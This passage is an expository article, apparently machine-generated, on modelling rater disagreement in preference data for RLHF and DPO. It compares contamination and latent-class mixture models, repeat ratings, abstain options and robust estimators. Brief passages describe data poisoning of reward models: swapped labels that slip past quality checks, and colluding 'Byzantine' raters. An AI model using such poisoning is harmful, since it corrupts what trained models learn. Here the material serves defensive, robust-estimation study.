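# Rater disagreement in comparison data: latent-class mixtures versus contamination models

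## Two explanations for raters who disagree

Comparison data record which of two or more items a rater preferred. Raters seldom all agree, and an analyst can explain a dissenting minority in two ways. A contamination model treats the dissenting answers as draws from a corruption distribution (slips, guesswork, sabotage) and tries to recover one set of scores despite them. A latent-class model, which is a kind of mixture model (a weighted sum of simpler models), treats the dissenters as one or more groups with coherent preferences of their own and estimates a set of scores for each group. AI developers who train language models on comparisons face this choice, and it affects what the models learn to do.

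A typical record comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. In an example that Liu, Shi and Sun reproduce in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Few people would disagree with that choice, but other comparisons are less clear-cut. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the influences on such judgments, and adds that two reasonable raters may disagree. One rater may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, and another may reward a confident tone although the answer is wrong. Preferring length could be a taste worth respecting, while rewarding a confident error is a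 mistake, but nobody can tell which happened from a record that shows only which response won.

Developers train language models on such records in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they start from a language model already fine-tuned on example answers and fit a reward model, a network that scores responses and tends to score preferred ones above rejected ones. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model toward high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. This works because, as Liu and colleagues derive, the reward of a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the optimally trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a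 term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Both methods normally use the same formula to relate scores to choices.

### From comparisons to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). It gives each item i a score θ_i and makes the chance that i beats j depend only on the difference between the two scores:

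P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j) = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

A score difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of ln 4, about 1.39, gives odds of four to one. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the odds, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Analysts set the overall level by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero.

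The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The rater picks the best item from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to w_i = exp(θ_i). For k items, with item 1 at the top and item k at the bottom, the probability of the ranking is

P(1 ≻ 2 ≻ … ≻ k) = w_1/(w_1 + … + w_k) × w_2/(w_2 + … + w_k) × … × w_(k−1)/(w_(k−1) + w_k).

Three items with w equal to 4, 2 and 1 are ranked in that order with probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38. With only two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

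Both models predict a fair amount of disagreement even between raters who share the same scores. If two such raters compare items whose scores differ by ln 4, each chooses the higher-scored item 80% of the time, so they disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Disagreement alone is therefore no reason to use a contamination model or latent classes; the data must also show a pattern that one set of scores cannot produce.

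### A panel of 100 raters

Suppose that 100 raters compare ten chatbot responses, five of them concise and five detailed, and that every comparison pits a concise response against a detailed one. There are 25 such pairs. Seventy raters score each concise response ln 4 above each detailed one, so they choose the concise response with probability 0.8. For the other thirty the gap has the same size and the opposite sign, and they choose the concise response with probability 0.2. If everyone answers equally many questions, the share of answers in favor of the concise response is

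0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives a gap of ln(0.62/0.38), about 0.49, which is roughly a third of the gap in either group. The model describes a panel in which every rater mildly prefers brevity, but no rater behaves that way.

Standard RLHF does this kind of pooling. *PEBS* (2026) points out that the usual objective merges many raters' preferences into one likelihood and drops the information about who gave which answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain that this assumes raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noisy observations of a common truth. They grant that the method has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. The raters in the panel of 100 do not, and their pooled score describes neither group.

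### One equation for both accounts

To do better, the analyst has to give the dissenting answers a place in the model. Both accounts put them in the same place:

P = (1−ε)P_θ + εQ.

Here P is the distribution of the observed answers, P_θ is the Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce model with scores θ, ε is the share of the data that doesn't come from P_θ, and Q is the distribution of that share. On the panel, ε is 0.3.

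Robust statisticians know the equation as Huber's contamination model, and *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) places no restrictions on Q. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, call Q and ε nuisance parameters, which the analyst does not know and is not interested in for their own sake. One of their examples is an election poll in which some participants hide their real opinion. The pollster wants to estimate the true support for each candidate and does not need to model how people lie.

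An analyst who fits latent classes uses the same sum but replaces Q with another Bradley–Terry model, P_θ′, and estimates θ′ along with θ and ε. Each additional class adds a term with its own weight and scores. Mollica and Tardella (2015), in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, built such a mixture for rankings from a population with unobserved groups. *MiCRo* (2025) applies the idea to AI preference data, with a separate reward function for each latent subpopulation and weights that depend on the prompt.

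So the accounts differ in what the analyst assumes about Q and in what she tries to estimate. For the simpler problem of estimating averages, *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) describes a robust method as returning a single vector close to the mean of the good data, and a robust mixture method as returning one vector per component.

The estimate of the majority's preference depends heavily on the assumptions about Q. Suppose an analyst knows only that the pooled rate is 0.62 and that ε is 0.3. If she assumes that the remainder favors detail exactly as strongly as the majority favors brevity, she solves 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.62 and finds that the majority chooses the concise response with probability p = 0.8, which is correct. If she assumes that the remainder toss coins, she gets 0.67. If she assumes nothing, the remainder might choose the concise response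 always or never, so p could lie anywhere from 0.46 to 0.89, and she cannot tell which style the majority prefers.

More answers of the same kind would not narrow this uncertainty. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that, for discrete distributions, the best guaranteed error in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is of order √(s/n) + ε, where n is the number of observations, s is the number of outcomes with nonzero probability, and ε is the contaminated fraction. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, but ε does not. Giving Q a parametric form is one way to avoid this limit, but the assumed form may be wrong, for example if thirty raters dissent for thirty different reasons and so do not share one θ′.

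The two explanations overlap. Bateni and Dalalyan compare five versions of contamination, the most general of which has an adversary who inspects the sample and then rewrites part of it. In another, parameter contamination, every outlier comes from the same family of distributions as the good data but with a different parameter. If the outliers all share one parameter, the result is in effect a two-class mixture. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016) study this case in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*. One of their populations follows the Bradley–Terry model and the other inverts its odds, so with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 their model reproduces the panel exactly. They call the smaller population adversarial because they have spammers and fake ratings in mind, but the same formula also fits thirty people who like detailed answers.

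The equation also doesn't identify P_θ as the component of interest. *Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2021) notes that, for algorithms built to withstand outliers, any component of a mixture could be the true distribution and the rest outliers. Contamination analysts usually require ε to be below one half, which makes P_θ the larger component. Without that limit, Qiao and Valiant observe in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2017), the real distribution and the adversary's are symmetrical, and no method can tell which is which. Some theorists therefore ask for a short list of candidate answers when the data of interest may be a minority. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) treats the case where the rest of the data come from other populations that the analyst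 knows little or nothing about.

The contamination model treats the judgments of the seventy raters as correct because they are the majority on the panel, and that majority depends on whom the organizers recruited. If the organizers recruited fifty more raters who like detail, the model would treat the judgments of the seventy as corrupted instead.

### Corrupted labels and corrupted raters

The equation can apply to single answers or to whole raters. If each observation is a single answer, its source, P_θ or Q, is chosen at random for every comparison, so any rater may sometimes give a corrupted answer. If each observation is a rater, the source is chosen at random once per rater, and all of a corrupted rater's answers come from Q.

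An early and influential RLHF paper used the label-level version. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on human comparisons of short video clips and supposed a 10% chance that the rater answers uniformly at random. That makes ε equal to 0.1 and Q a fair coin:

P(i beats j) = 0.9σ(θ_i − θ_j) + 0.05.

Under this formula, raters pick the worse option one time in twenty even in the most lopsided comparison, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model that probability falls to zero as the gap between the options grows. They reasoned that people err at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that they did not explain the 10% figure, and estimates the share from data instead.

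Label-level corruption can also be deliberate. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 0 to 50% of the comparisons in a chatbot dataset and trained reward models on the result. With 10% of the labels swapped, the models' accuracy on pairs dropped by only 0.9 percentage points, too little to set off most quality checks.

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) illustrates the rater-level version with a survey in which some users deliberately bias their answers. Knowing which answers came from the same rater helps considerably. Qiao and Valiant consider many sources that each supply a batch of k answers, where a fraction ε of the sources may be corrupted arbitrarily. If the honest sources all follow one distribution, the best achievable error is of order ε/√k, so collecting 25 answers per rater instead of one cuts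 the error to about a fifth. This is because corrupt sources can shift the distribution of whole batches by at most ε, while small differences between two candidate distributions add up over a batch and become easier to detect. Their proof that an algorithm achieves this error only covers ε below 1/900, far below the panel's 0.3.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) bring the distinction into reinforcement learning in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. They note that most robust methods in that field judge each comparison separately. Their method gives each rater k a trust value α_k and sets the probability that the rater prefers i to j to σ(α_k(θ_i − θ_j)), where all raters share one set of scores θ. A positive α_k means that the rater follows the shared scores, zero means that the rater chooses at random, and a negative value means that the rater systematically reverses them. On the panel,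 a value of 1 for the seventy and −1 for the thirty fits perfectly. Training then reverses the thirty's answers and uses them as further evidence for brevity. This recovers useful information if the thirty are saboteurs, but if they simply like detailed answers, it counts their votes against what they prefer.

The pooled rate doesn't show whether disagreement arises at the level of raters or of individual labels. Suppose all 100 raters choose the concise response with probability 0.8, and a software fault reverses 30% of the labels at random. The pooled share is again 0.62, but each rater's recorded labels now favor the concise response about 62% of the time, whereas before, seventy raters were near 80% and thirty near 20%. Labels linked to individual raters can reveal this difference, but anonymous labels may not distinguish the two explanations at all, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?*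 (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows.

An analyst can combine the two explanations. *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (2018) uses a model that gives each ranker a yes-or-no indicator of reliability, assigns each to a latent group with its own Plackett–Luce scores, and estimates the number of groups from the data. A model of this type could keep the panel's thirty as a group and still discount a rater in either group who clicks at random.

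## Check whether the data can separate the two explanations

Before fitting either model, the analyst should check whether her data can distinguish between them. Anonymous labels, which don't record which rater gave which answer, often can't. A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, but recording a few extra facts when collecting the data helps.

### Flipped labels and reversed scores

The obstacle comes from a property of the logistic function: 1 − σ(d) = σ(−d) for any score difference d. Flipping a rater's label therefore changes the odds in the same way as reversing the sign of all her scores. Suppose that every rater shares the scores θ and that a fault flips each label with probability ε. The chance that the record favors i over j is

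(1−ε)σ(θ_i − θ_j) + ε[1 − σ(θ_i − θ_j)] = (1−ε)σ(θ_i − θ_j) + εσ(θ_j − θ_i).

The contamination model flips some comparisons at random. The mixture model has two latent classes of raters, and a share ε of the raters holds the mirror image of the majority's scores. Both models give the pooled rate of 0.62 on the panel of 100 raters. They give the same pooled rate as each other for every pair of items, so adding pairs doesn't help separate them.

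A poor fit doesn't separate the two explanations either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of several. But flipped labels can also cause a poor fit. For example, if the scores of three responses a, b and c are separated by gaps of ln 4, raters who share these scores prefer a to b and b to c 80% of the time, and a to c 94% of the time. Flipping 30% of the labels changes these rates to 62%, 62% and 68%. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the two 62% rates predicts 73% for a over c, so with enough answers the analyst would notice that one set of scores doesn't fit. She couldn't tell whether flipped labels were the cause, because the three rates would be the same if 30% of raters had the opposite scores.

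When the camps are equal in size, even the overall preference disappears. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) consider a population in which half the raters have some preference and the other half have its exact opposite. Every pair splits 50:50, however strongly the two camps feel, so anonymous labels from this population look the same as labels from indifferent raters.

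Real dissenters rarely reverse the majority's preference on every pair. People who like detailed answers probably agree with everyone else that a correct answer beats a wrong one, so a constant flip rate cannot reproduce their labels. But error rates can also vary from pair to pair, for instance if raters make more mistakes on long responses, and a contamination model that leaves the corruption distribution Q unrestricted can match any labels these dissenters produce. An analyst who has only anonymous labels must therefore rely on assumptions about Q to separate the two explanations.

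### What one percentage leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues make this precise without assuming a Bradley–Terry model. They consider one query at a time, meaning a prompt with two candidate responses. Each rater has a stable hidden type z and reacts in one of three ways: +1 if she prefers the first response, −1 if she prefers the second, and 0 if she has no strict preference. A zero may be a tie, a refusal or a feeling that the two can't be compared. Write m(z) for the average reaction of raters of type z and a(z) for their chance of a zero. Three quantities then describe the population:

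- μ, the average of m(z) over raters, is the overall preference.
- τ, the variance of m(z) over raters, is the persistent disagreement.
- α, the average of a(z) over raters, is the share of reactions without a strict preference.

Labels vary even when all raters are of one type, because each rater answers partly at random. τ excludes that variation and measures only how much raters' long-run averages differ. On the panel, with +1 for the concise response, a majority rater averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and a minority rater averages −0.6. That gives μ = 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24 and τ = 0.36 − 0.24² = 0.302, and α is zero because everyone has a preference.

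Most comparison tasks force a choice. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater whose reaction is zero then tosses a fair coin. The share of answers for the first response becomes (1 + μ)/2, which depends on μ alone. Anonymous forced choices therefore determine μ and restrict the other two quantities only through the bounds

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The bounds hold because a rater who has no preference a fraction a of the time cannot have an average m further from zero than 1 − a. Averaging this over raters gives the bound on α. Since m lies between −1 and 1, m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m², which equals τ + μ², is at most 1 − α. This gives the bound on τ. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every combination inside the bounds, so tightening the bounds requires more information.

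For a pooled rate of 0.62, α can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.76 and τ anywhere from 0 to 0.942. That rate could arise if every rater chooses the concise response 62% of the time, if 62% of raters always choose it and 38% never do, or if 24% always choose it and the other 76% have no preference and choose at random. Both ranges narrow as raters approach unanimity. At a rate of 0.95, τ cannot exceed 0.19 and α cannot exceed 0.1.

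No statistical test can therefore do better than chance here. Suppose a test takes the anonymous labels and returns either "flipped labels" or "two groups." The labels have the same distribution in both cases, so the test returns "two groups" with the same probability p in both. It is wrong with probability p when a fault flipped the labels and with probability 1 − p when there are two groups. The larger of these is at least one half, which is the error probability of a coin toss. This holds for any sample size and any finite number of queries.

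Assuming that undecided raters flip a fair coin is generous, because they may lean toward one side, such as the longer response. If they pick the first response with probability λ, the average label is μ + (2λ − 1)α, and anonymous labels no longer determine even μ. When a fifth of the reactions are undecided and undecided raters pick the longer response 80% of the time, the longer response's share of the answers is six percentage points higher than it would be with a fair coin.

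Some evidence suggests that unstable answers lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale. The less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so their inconsistency didn't simply average out.

### Asking the same rater twice

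Suppose that the organizers show a rater the same query on two occasions. Two labels coded +1 and −1 differ with probability (1 − c)/2, where c is the average of their product. For labels from two different raters, c is μ². For two labels from one rater, c is the average of m(z)², or μ² + τ, provided that her second answer doesn't depend on her first except through her type. Subtracting one disagreement rate from the other leaves

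(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement within raters) = τ/2.

Here is the calculation for three populations that all choose the concise response 62% of the time:

| Population | Between raters | Within raters | Difference | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters all alike, 30% of labels flipped independently | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% prefer concise responses, 30% prefer detailed ones | 0.471 | 0.320 | 0.151 | 0.302 |
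| 40% prefer concise responses, 60% toss coins | 0.471 | 0.428 | 0.043 | 0.086 |

Disagreement between raters is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.471 in every row, because it depends only on the pooled rate. With independent flips, each recorded answer favors the concise response with probability 0.62 regardless of the rater, so raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. In the 70/30 population, each rater contradicts herself only 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. When 60% of raters toss coins, the attentive 40% also contradict themselves 32% of the time, but the coin-tossers do so half the time, so the average is 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.428.

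Repeats therefore distinguish flipped labels from the panel's two groups. The coin-tossers have no preferences that a second set of scores could describe, but τ is still above zero because a rater who always tosses coins differs persistently from one who pays attention. So a positive τ doesn't prove that the dissenters are a coherent minority.

The size of the gap can rule out coin-tossing alone, but not sabotage. If every rater either tosses coins or shares one preference, then at a pooled rate of 0.62 the average of m² cannot exceed 0.24, so τ is at most 0.182 and the gap at most 0.091. The panel's gap is 0.151. Thirty raters who share the majority's taste but deliberately give the opposite answer would produce the same 0.471, 0.320 and 0.151 as thirty who like detail, and repeating the question any number of times won't distinguish the two groups.

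Raters can also disagree consistently just because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another looks for emotional support or for advice she can act on. Both may still pass any repeat test. Saravanan and colleagues likewise warn that τ may reflect different rubrics as easily as different values. If the instructions caused the split, the organizers should rewrite them before anyone fits a latent class to it.

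All of this assumes that raters judge the pair afresh the second time, but they may remember their first answer. In a panel with no groups, suppose every rater chooses the concise response with probability 0.62. If raters give their remembered answer on 32% of the repeats, disagreement within raters falls from 0.471 to 0.320, which is the same gap the 70/30 panel produces.

A longer delay between a rater's two answers weakens memory of the first but gives the rater more time to change. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stress or distressing material may shift what raters reward while they work, possibly for many raters at once. If they are right, two answers from the same bad afternoon would make a temporary state look like a stable rater type, while one answer from a good day and one from a bad day would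 hide some of the real differences between raters.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a workable procedure. Annotators rated how similar two model responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in the opposite order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Different annotators agreed much less on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Persistent disagreement would produce this pattern, but the gap formula doesn't apply because the two figures are on different scales.

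A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will look perfectly consistent if a repeated pair keeps the same order. Shuffling the order each time makes her answers look random, which is how the analyst should treat them.

### Letting raters abstain

The share of raters who use an abstain option measures α directly, and the remaining answers give μ. An abstain option doesn't measure τ. On the panel of 100, nobody would abstain, and the answers would split 62 to 38 whether the cause was flipped labels or two groups.

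Saravanan and colleagues show that an analyst needs both repeats and an abstain option to tell apart three populations whose forced choices all split 50:50. In a fickle population, every rater has a preference each time, but its direction varies at random. In an indifferent population, nobody ever has a preference. In a divided population, half the raters always prefer the first response and half always prefer the second. Repeating the comparisons identifies the divided population, because its raters never contradict themselves, while fickle and indifferent raters both do so half the time. Adding an abstain option then distinguishes the indifferent population from the fickle one, because every indifferent rater abstains.

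The option would also help with the coin-tossers in the table. Those who see no difference between the responses can say so, whereas careless raters will probably keep clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues found a likely candidate for the first group in PRISM. She scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and may have had no opinion about it.

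An abstention can still mean either that a rater finds two responses equally good or that they can't compare them, and offering a separate button for each shows how common each is. Asking twice shows whether abstaining is a stable habit, and whether the raters who abstain most lean toward one side when they do choose. Raters do seem to differ in how often they abstain. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which compares ways of collecting expert aesthetic judgments, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Annotators who declared more ties tended to agree less with the consensus, perhaps because they called a tie where there was a real difference in quality.

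### How many answers it takes

Saravanan and colleagues tested their scheme only on synthetic data. They generated 360 queries in three equal groups: one with little persistent disagreement and few undecided reactions (τ and α both 0.02), one with τ raised to 0.35, and one with α raised to 0.35. All three groups used the same values of μ, so forced choices alone could not distinguish them. Each query had 512 anonymous labels, between 2 and 64 repeat pairs, and an equal number of labels with an abstain option. For each query, they then used whether the estimates of τ and α exceeded 0.15 to decide whether to average the disagreement away, model it or ask for more feedback.

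With repeats alone, the rule identified the queries with persistent disagreement but missed the undecided ones. With abstentions alone, it identified the undecided queries but confused the other two groups. It reliably identified all three groups only when it had both. The baseline that used only anonymous labels scored at chance, but that was guaranteed by the design because it gave every query the same verdict. The simulated raters also satisfied every assumption in the proofs, including fair coins and independent repeats, so the experiment checks the mathematics but provides no evidence about human raters.

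The paper also gives sample sizes that guarantee a correct verdict on every query with probability at least 1 − δ. If there are N queries and each true τ and α lies at least Γ away from its cutoff, it is enough to collect, for each query,

- (32/Γ²) ln(6N/δ) repeat pairs,
- (128/Γ²) ln(6N/δ) anonymous labels,
- (2/Γ²) ln(6N/δ) labels with an abstain option.

For a single query with a margin of 0.1 and an error probability of 0.05, that comes to about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 anonymous labels and 960 abstention labels. Few developers would pay for that much data on one query. The abstention figure is the smallest because abstention labels measure α directly, while the analyst has to calculate τ from two other estimates.

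These numbers come from a worst-case inequality, and an analyst can learn something useful from far fewer answers. On the panel, the product of a rater's two answers has a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.93, so a hundred raters who each answer one query twice would give a standard error of about 0.09. If the pooled rate is already well known, a τ of 0.302 would lie more than three standard errors above zero. The coin-tossers' 0.086 would be too small to detect with a hundred raters, and putting it two standard errors above zero would take about 525 repeat pairs. Pooling similar queries helps, but five repeats from one rater provide less information than one repeat from each of five raters, because one rater's repeats all depend on that person's type.

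### What to record when collecting comparisons

Organizers should store an identifier for each rater with every answer. A random code is enough. Without identifiers, the analyst cannot compute disagreement within raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the RLHF datasets available for analysis often include timestamps, while rater identifiers are less dependable. It also helps to keep timestamps, to check for drift, and the order in which the responses appeared, to check for raters who favor one side of the screen.

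Each rater should answer several comparisons. If everyone answers all 25 pairs once, a rater who likes brevity picks the concise response about 20 times, one who likes detail about 5 times, and a coin-tosser 12 or 13 times. Each count has a standard deviation of 2 to 2.5, so the counts separate detail-lovers from coin-tossers even without repeating any pairs. They don't separate detail-lovers from saboteurs, so the organizers should include some comparisons with an undisputed answer, which detail-lovers will get right.

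Linking even two comparisons to the same rater is useful. Shirali and colleagues show that no method can learn the average of raters' rewards from anonymous comparisons, but that knowing which pairs of comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. Very flexible reward models need more comparisons per rater. Chidambaram and colleagues find that the number of varied comparisons needed to determine one rater's preferences grows with the number of parameters in the reward model.

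They recommend asking raters to choose the best of three responses instead of two. Suppose that half the raters give three responses Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 2 and 4. Raters split 50:50 between any two of the responses, but when they see all three, they choose the second 29% of the time and each of the others 36% of the time. No single set of scores produces both results, so the division can be detected without rater identifiers. Recovering each class's scores requires further conditions.

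Repeats cost money and can lower the quality of the answers. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that retesting encourages carelessness and lower standards as raters tire. Ghafouri and colleagues and Saravanan and colleagues both suggest repeating only a small subset, which is a reasonable compromise. The organizers should draw it mainly from queries on which raters split fairly evenly, since near-unanimous queries can contain little persistent disagreement. They should space the two showings of each query well apart and randomize the order of the responses each time.

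Raters should also be able to abstain, ideally with one button for "equally good" and another for "can't compare." A few pairs of identical responses, which *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used as an attention check, show which raters use the buttons sensibly.

Analysts who inherit a dataset often have none of this. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because, in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. The analyst can still recruit new raters and have them answer a few hundred of the old queries twice. Those answers will describe the new raters, so she will have to argue that the original raters were similar.

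## Fit a contamination model

Methods for fitting a contamination model differ mainly in what they assume about the corrupted answers. Most have a setting that controls how much less weight they give to dissenting answers, and on the panel of 100 raters that setting largely determines the result.

### Four kinds of corruption

Independent flips, which reverse every label with the same probability ε, are the easiest to correct. An analyst who knows that ε is 0.3 can recover the true rate of 0.8 from the pooled 0.62, as shown earlier. The correction divides by 1 − 2ε, or 0.4, which multiplies the standard error by 2.5, so she needs about six times as many labels for the same precision.

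If she doesn't know ε, three responses can be enough to estimate it, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and ε is, as usual, assumed to be below one half. Suppose responses a, b and c are separated by equal gaps. Flips shrink every rate's distance from 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so they don't change the ratio between two such distances. As the gaps grow, the ratio of the distance for a over c to the distance for a over b falls from nearly 2 to nearly 1. The ratio therefore determines the gaps, which together with the observed rates determine ε.

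*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tests two variants of DPO that use a known flip rate ε. If ℓ is the loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss on its reverse, rDPO minimizes [(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1 − 2ε). The average of this loss over the random flips equals the loss on the clean labels, so on the panel it brings the fitted rate back to 0.8. cDPO smooths the labels by minimizing (1 − ε)ℓ + εℓ′. Its fitted rate on the panel is 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.548, which is further from 0.8 than the pooled 0.62.

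Coin-tossing raters weaken the recorded preference but never reverse it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use the same coin-tossing formula as Christiano and colleagues, but let each annotator have her own probability θ of answering seriously. In anonymous labels, tossing a coin on a share 2ε of the questions looks the same as flipping a share ε. With rater identifiers, an operator can estimate θ for each person from golden questions, which have a nearly certain answer and look like ordinary ones. A rater who gets 80% of them right has a θ of about 0.6, since coin-tossing accounts for as many right answers as wrong ones. In experiments on the survey platform Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that such questions revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks. (A latent-class model can instead absorb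 these raters in a noise class.)

Sparse outliers can take almost any form, but they have to be rare. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, apply this assumption to graded comparisons, in which a rater reports how much she prefers i to j. Their robust version of HodgeRank, a ranking method, models each report as θ_i − θ_j + γ plus ordinary noise, where γ is zero for most reports, and adds a penalty of λ|γ|. If λ is 1 and a rater reports −3 on a pair whose fitted difference is +1, the report misses by 4. The method sets γ to −3, so only the remaining miss of 1 influences the scores. The method can detect outliers because they create cycles, such as a over b, b over c and c over a, which no set of scores can reproduce. Xu and colleagues prove that it does so if the outliers are large enough and the compared pairs are chosen at random.

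The strongest adversary may inspect the data and rewrite any share ε of it. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) studies a version in which whole raters are corrupt. These "Byzantine" raters know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm, and they can collude. If a fixed share of raters are Byzantine and vote for the worse item, the error of Rank Centrality, a standard method, can stay substantial however many items there are. The proposed remedy takes each rater's answers about one item and its rivals, adds them up under every possible combination of plus and minus signs, and flags raters whose totals lie far from the median. If it flags too many raters on some combination, it removes them. It then runs Rank Centrality on the remaining raters' answers.

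This works as long as honest raters outnumber corrupt ones by a fixed margin, but the guarantee requires a lot of data. If 30% of raters are corrupt and each item has five rivals, as on the panel, the theorem applies only with at least 563 answers per pair.

### Trim the least likely labels

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow an attacker to alter up to a share ε of the comparisons, including the features that describe the options. Their estimator chooses the scores and the data to keep at the same time:

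maximize, over θ and over sets S containing (1 − ε)N comparisons, the sum over S of log P_θ(label).

Searching every possible set would take too long, so they alternate between two simpler steps:

1. Given the current scores, keep the (1 − ε)N labels that the model finds most probable.
2. Refit the scores to those labels, and return to step 1 unless the likelihood has almost stopped improving.

In an example with 100 labels from the panel, 62 favor concise responses, 38 favor detailed ones, and ε is set to the correct value of 0.3. Once the fitted scores favor brevity, every concise label is more probable than every detailed one, so the method drops 30 detailed labels and keeps 62 concise and 8 detailed. The refitted gap is ln(62/8) = 2.05, and another round changes nothing. The majority's true gap is 1.39, so trimming suppresses the minority and overstates how strongly the majority prefers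 brevity.

The reason is that the majority sometimes chooses detailed responses too. On average, its raters supply 56 of the concise labels and 14 of the detailed ones, while the minority supplies 6 and 24. Trimming drops 30 detailed labels regardless of their source, so about 11 of them come from the majority, and it keeps the minority's 6 concise labels. The fitted rate of 62/70, or 0.89, is the top of the range that an unrestricted Q allows, so trimming amounts to assuming that every corrupted label favored the detailed response. The bias appears even without corruption. If all 100 labels came from the majority and the analyst trimmed 10% as a precaution, 80 concise and 10 detailed labels would remain, and the gap would be 2.08.

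If the analyst can identify the thirty raters, discarding all their answers avoids this problem. That leaves 56 concise and 14 detailed labels, so the gap is exactly ln 4.

The result can also depend on the starting point. Mandal and colleagues start with all scores at zero, where every label has probability one half, so the first choice of 70 labels is arbitrary. If that choice happened to include all 38 detailed labels and 32 concise ones, the refitted scores would slightly favor detail, and the procedure would stay at that solution. Its likelihood is much lower than that of the solution above, but the convergence proof guarantees only an approximate stationary point. Starting from the ordinary fit to all the labels avoids this problem on the panel.

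Mandal and colleagues prove that the error in the scores is roughly proportional to ε, provided that the comparisons vary enough in every feature. They then train a policy on the estimated rewards. Its shortfall from the best policy is of order ε, √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on how well the data cover the relevant behavior. With 1% corruption, these are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. The empirical support is thin. They report preliminary simulations in a grid world with a linear reward and leave language models to future work.

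### Add a penalized correction to each comparison

In 2024, R3M carried the idea behind robust HodgeRank over to reward models. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction δ_i to the score difference in each comparison:

P(recorded label i) = σ(r_w − r_l + δ_i).

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. An honest comparison has δ_i = 0. A positive δ_i lets the model account for a label that contradicts its rewards without changing them. Training charges λ|δ_i| for each correction, which keeps most of them at zero. For fixed rewards, the best correction is

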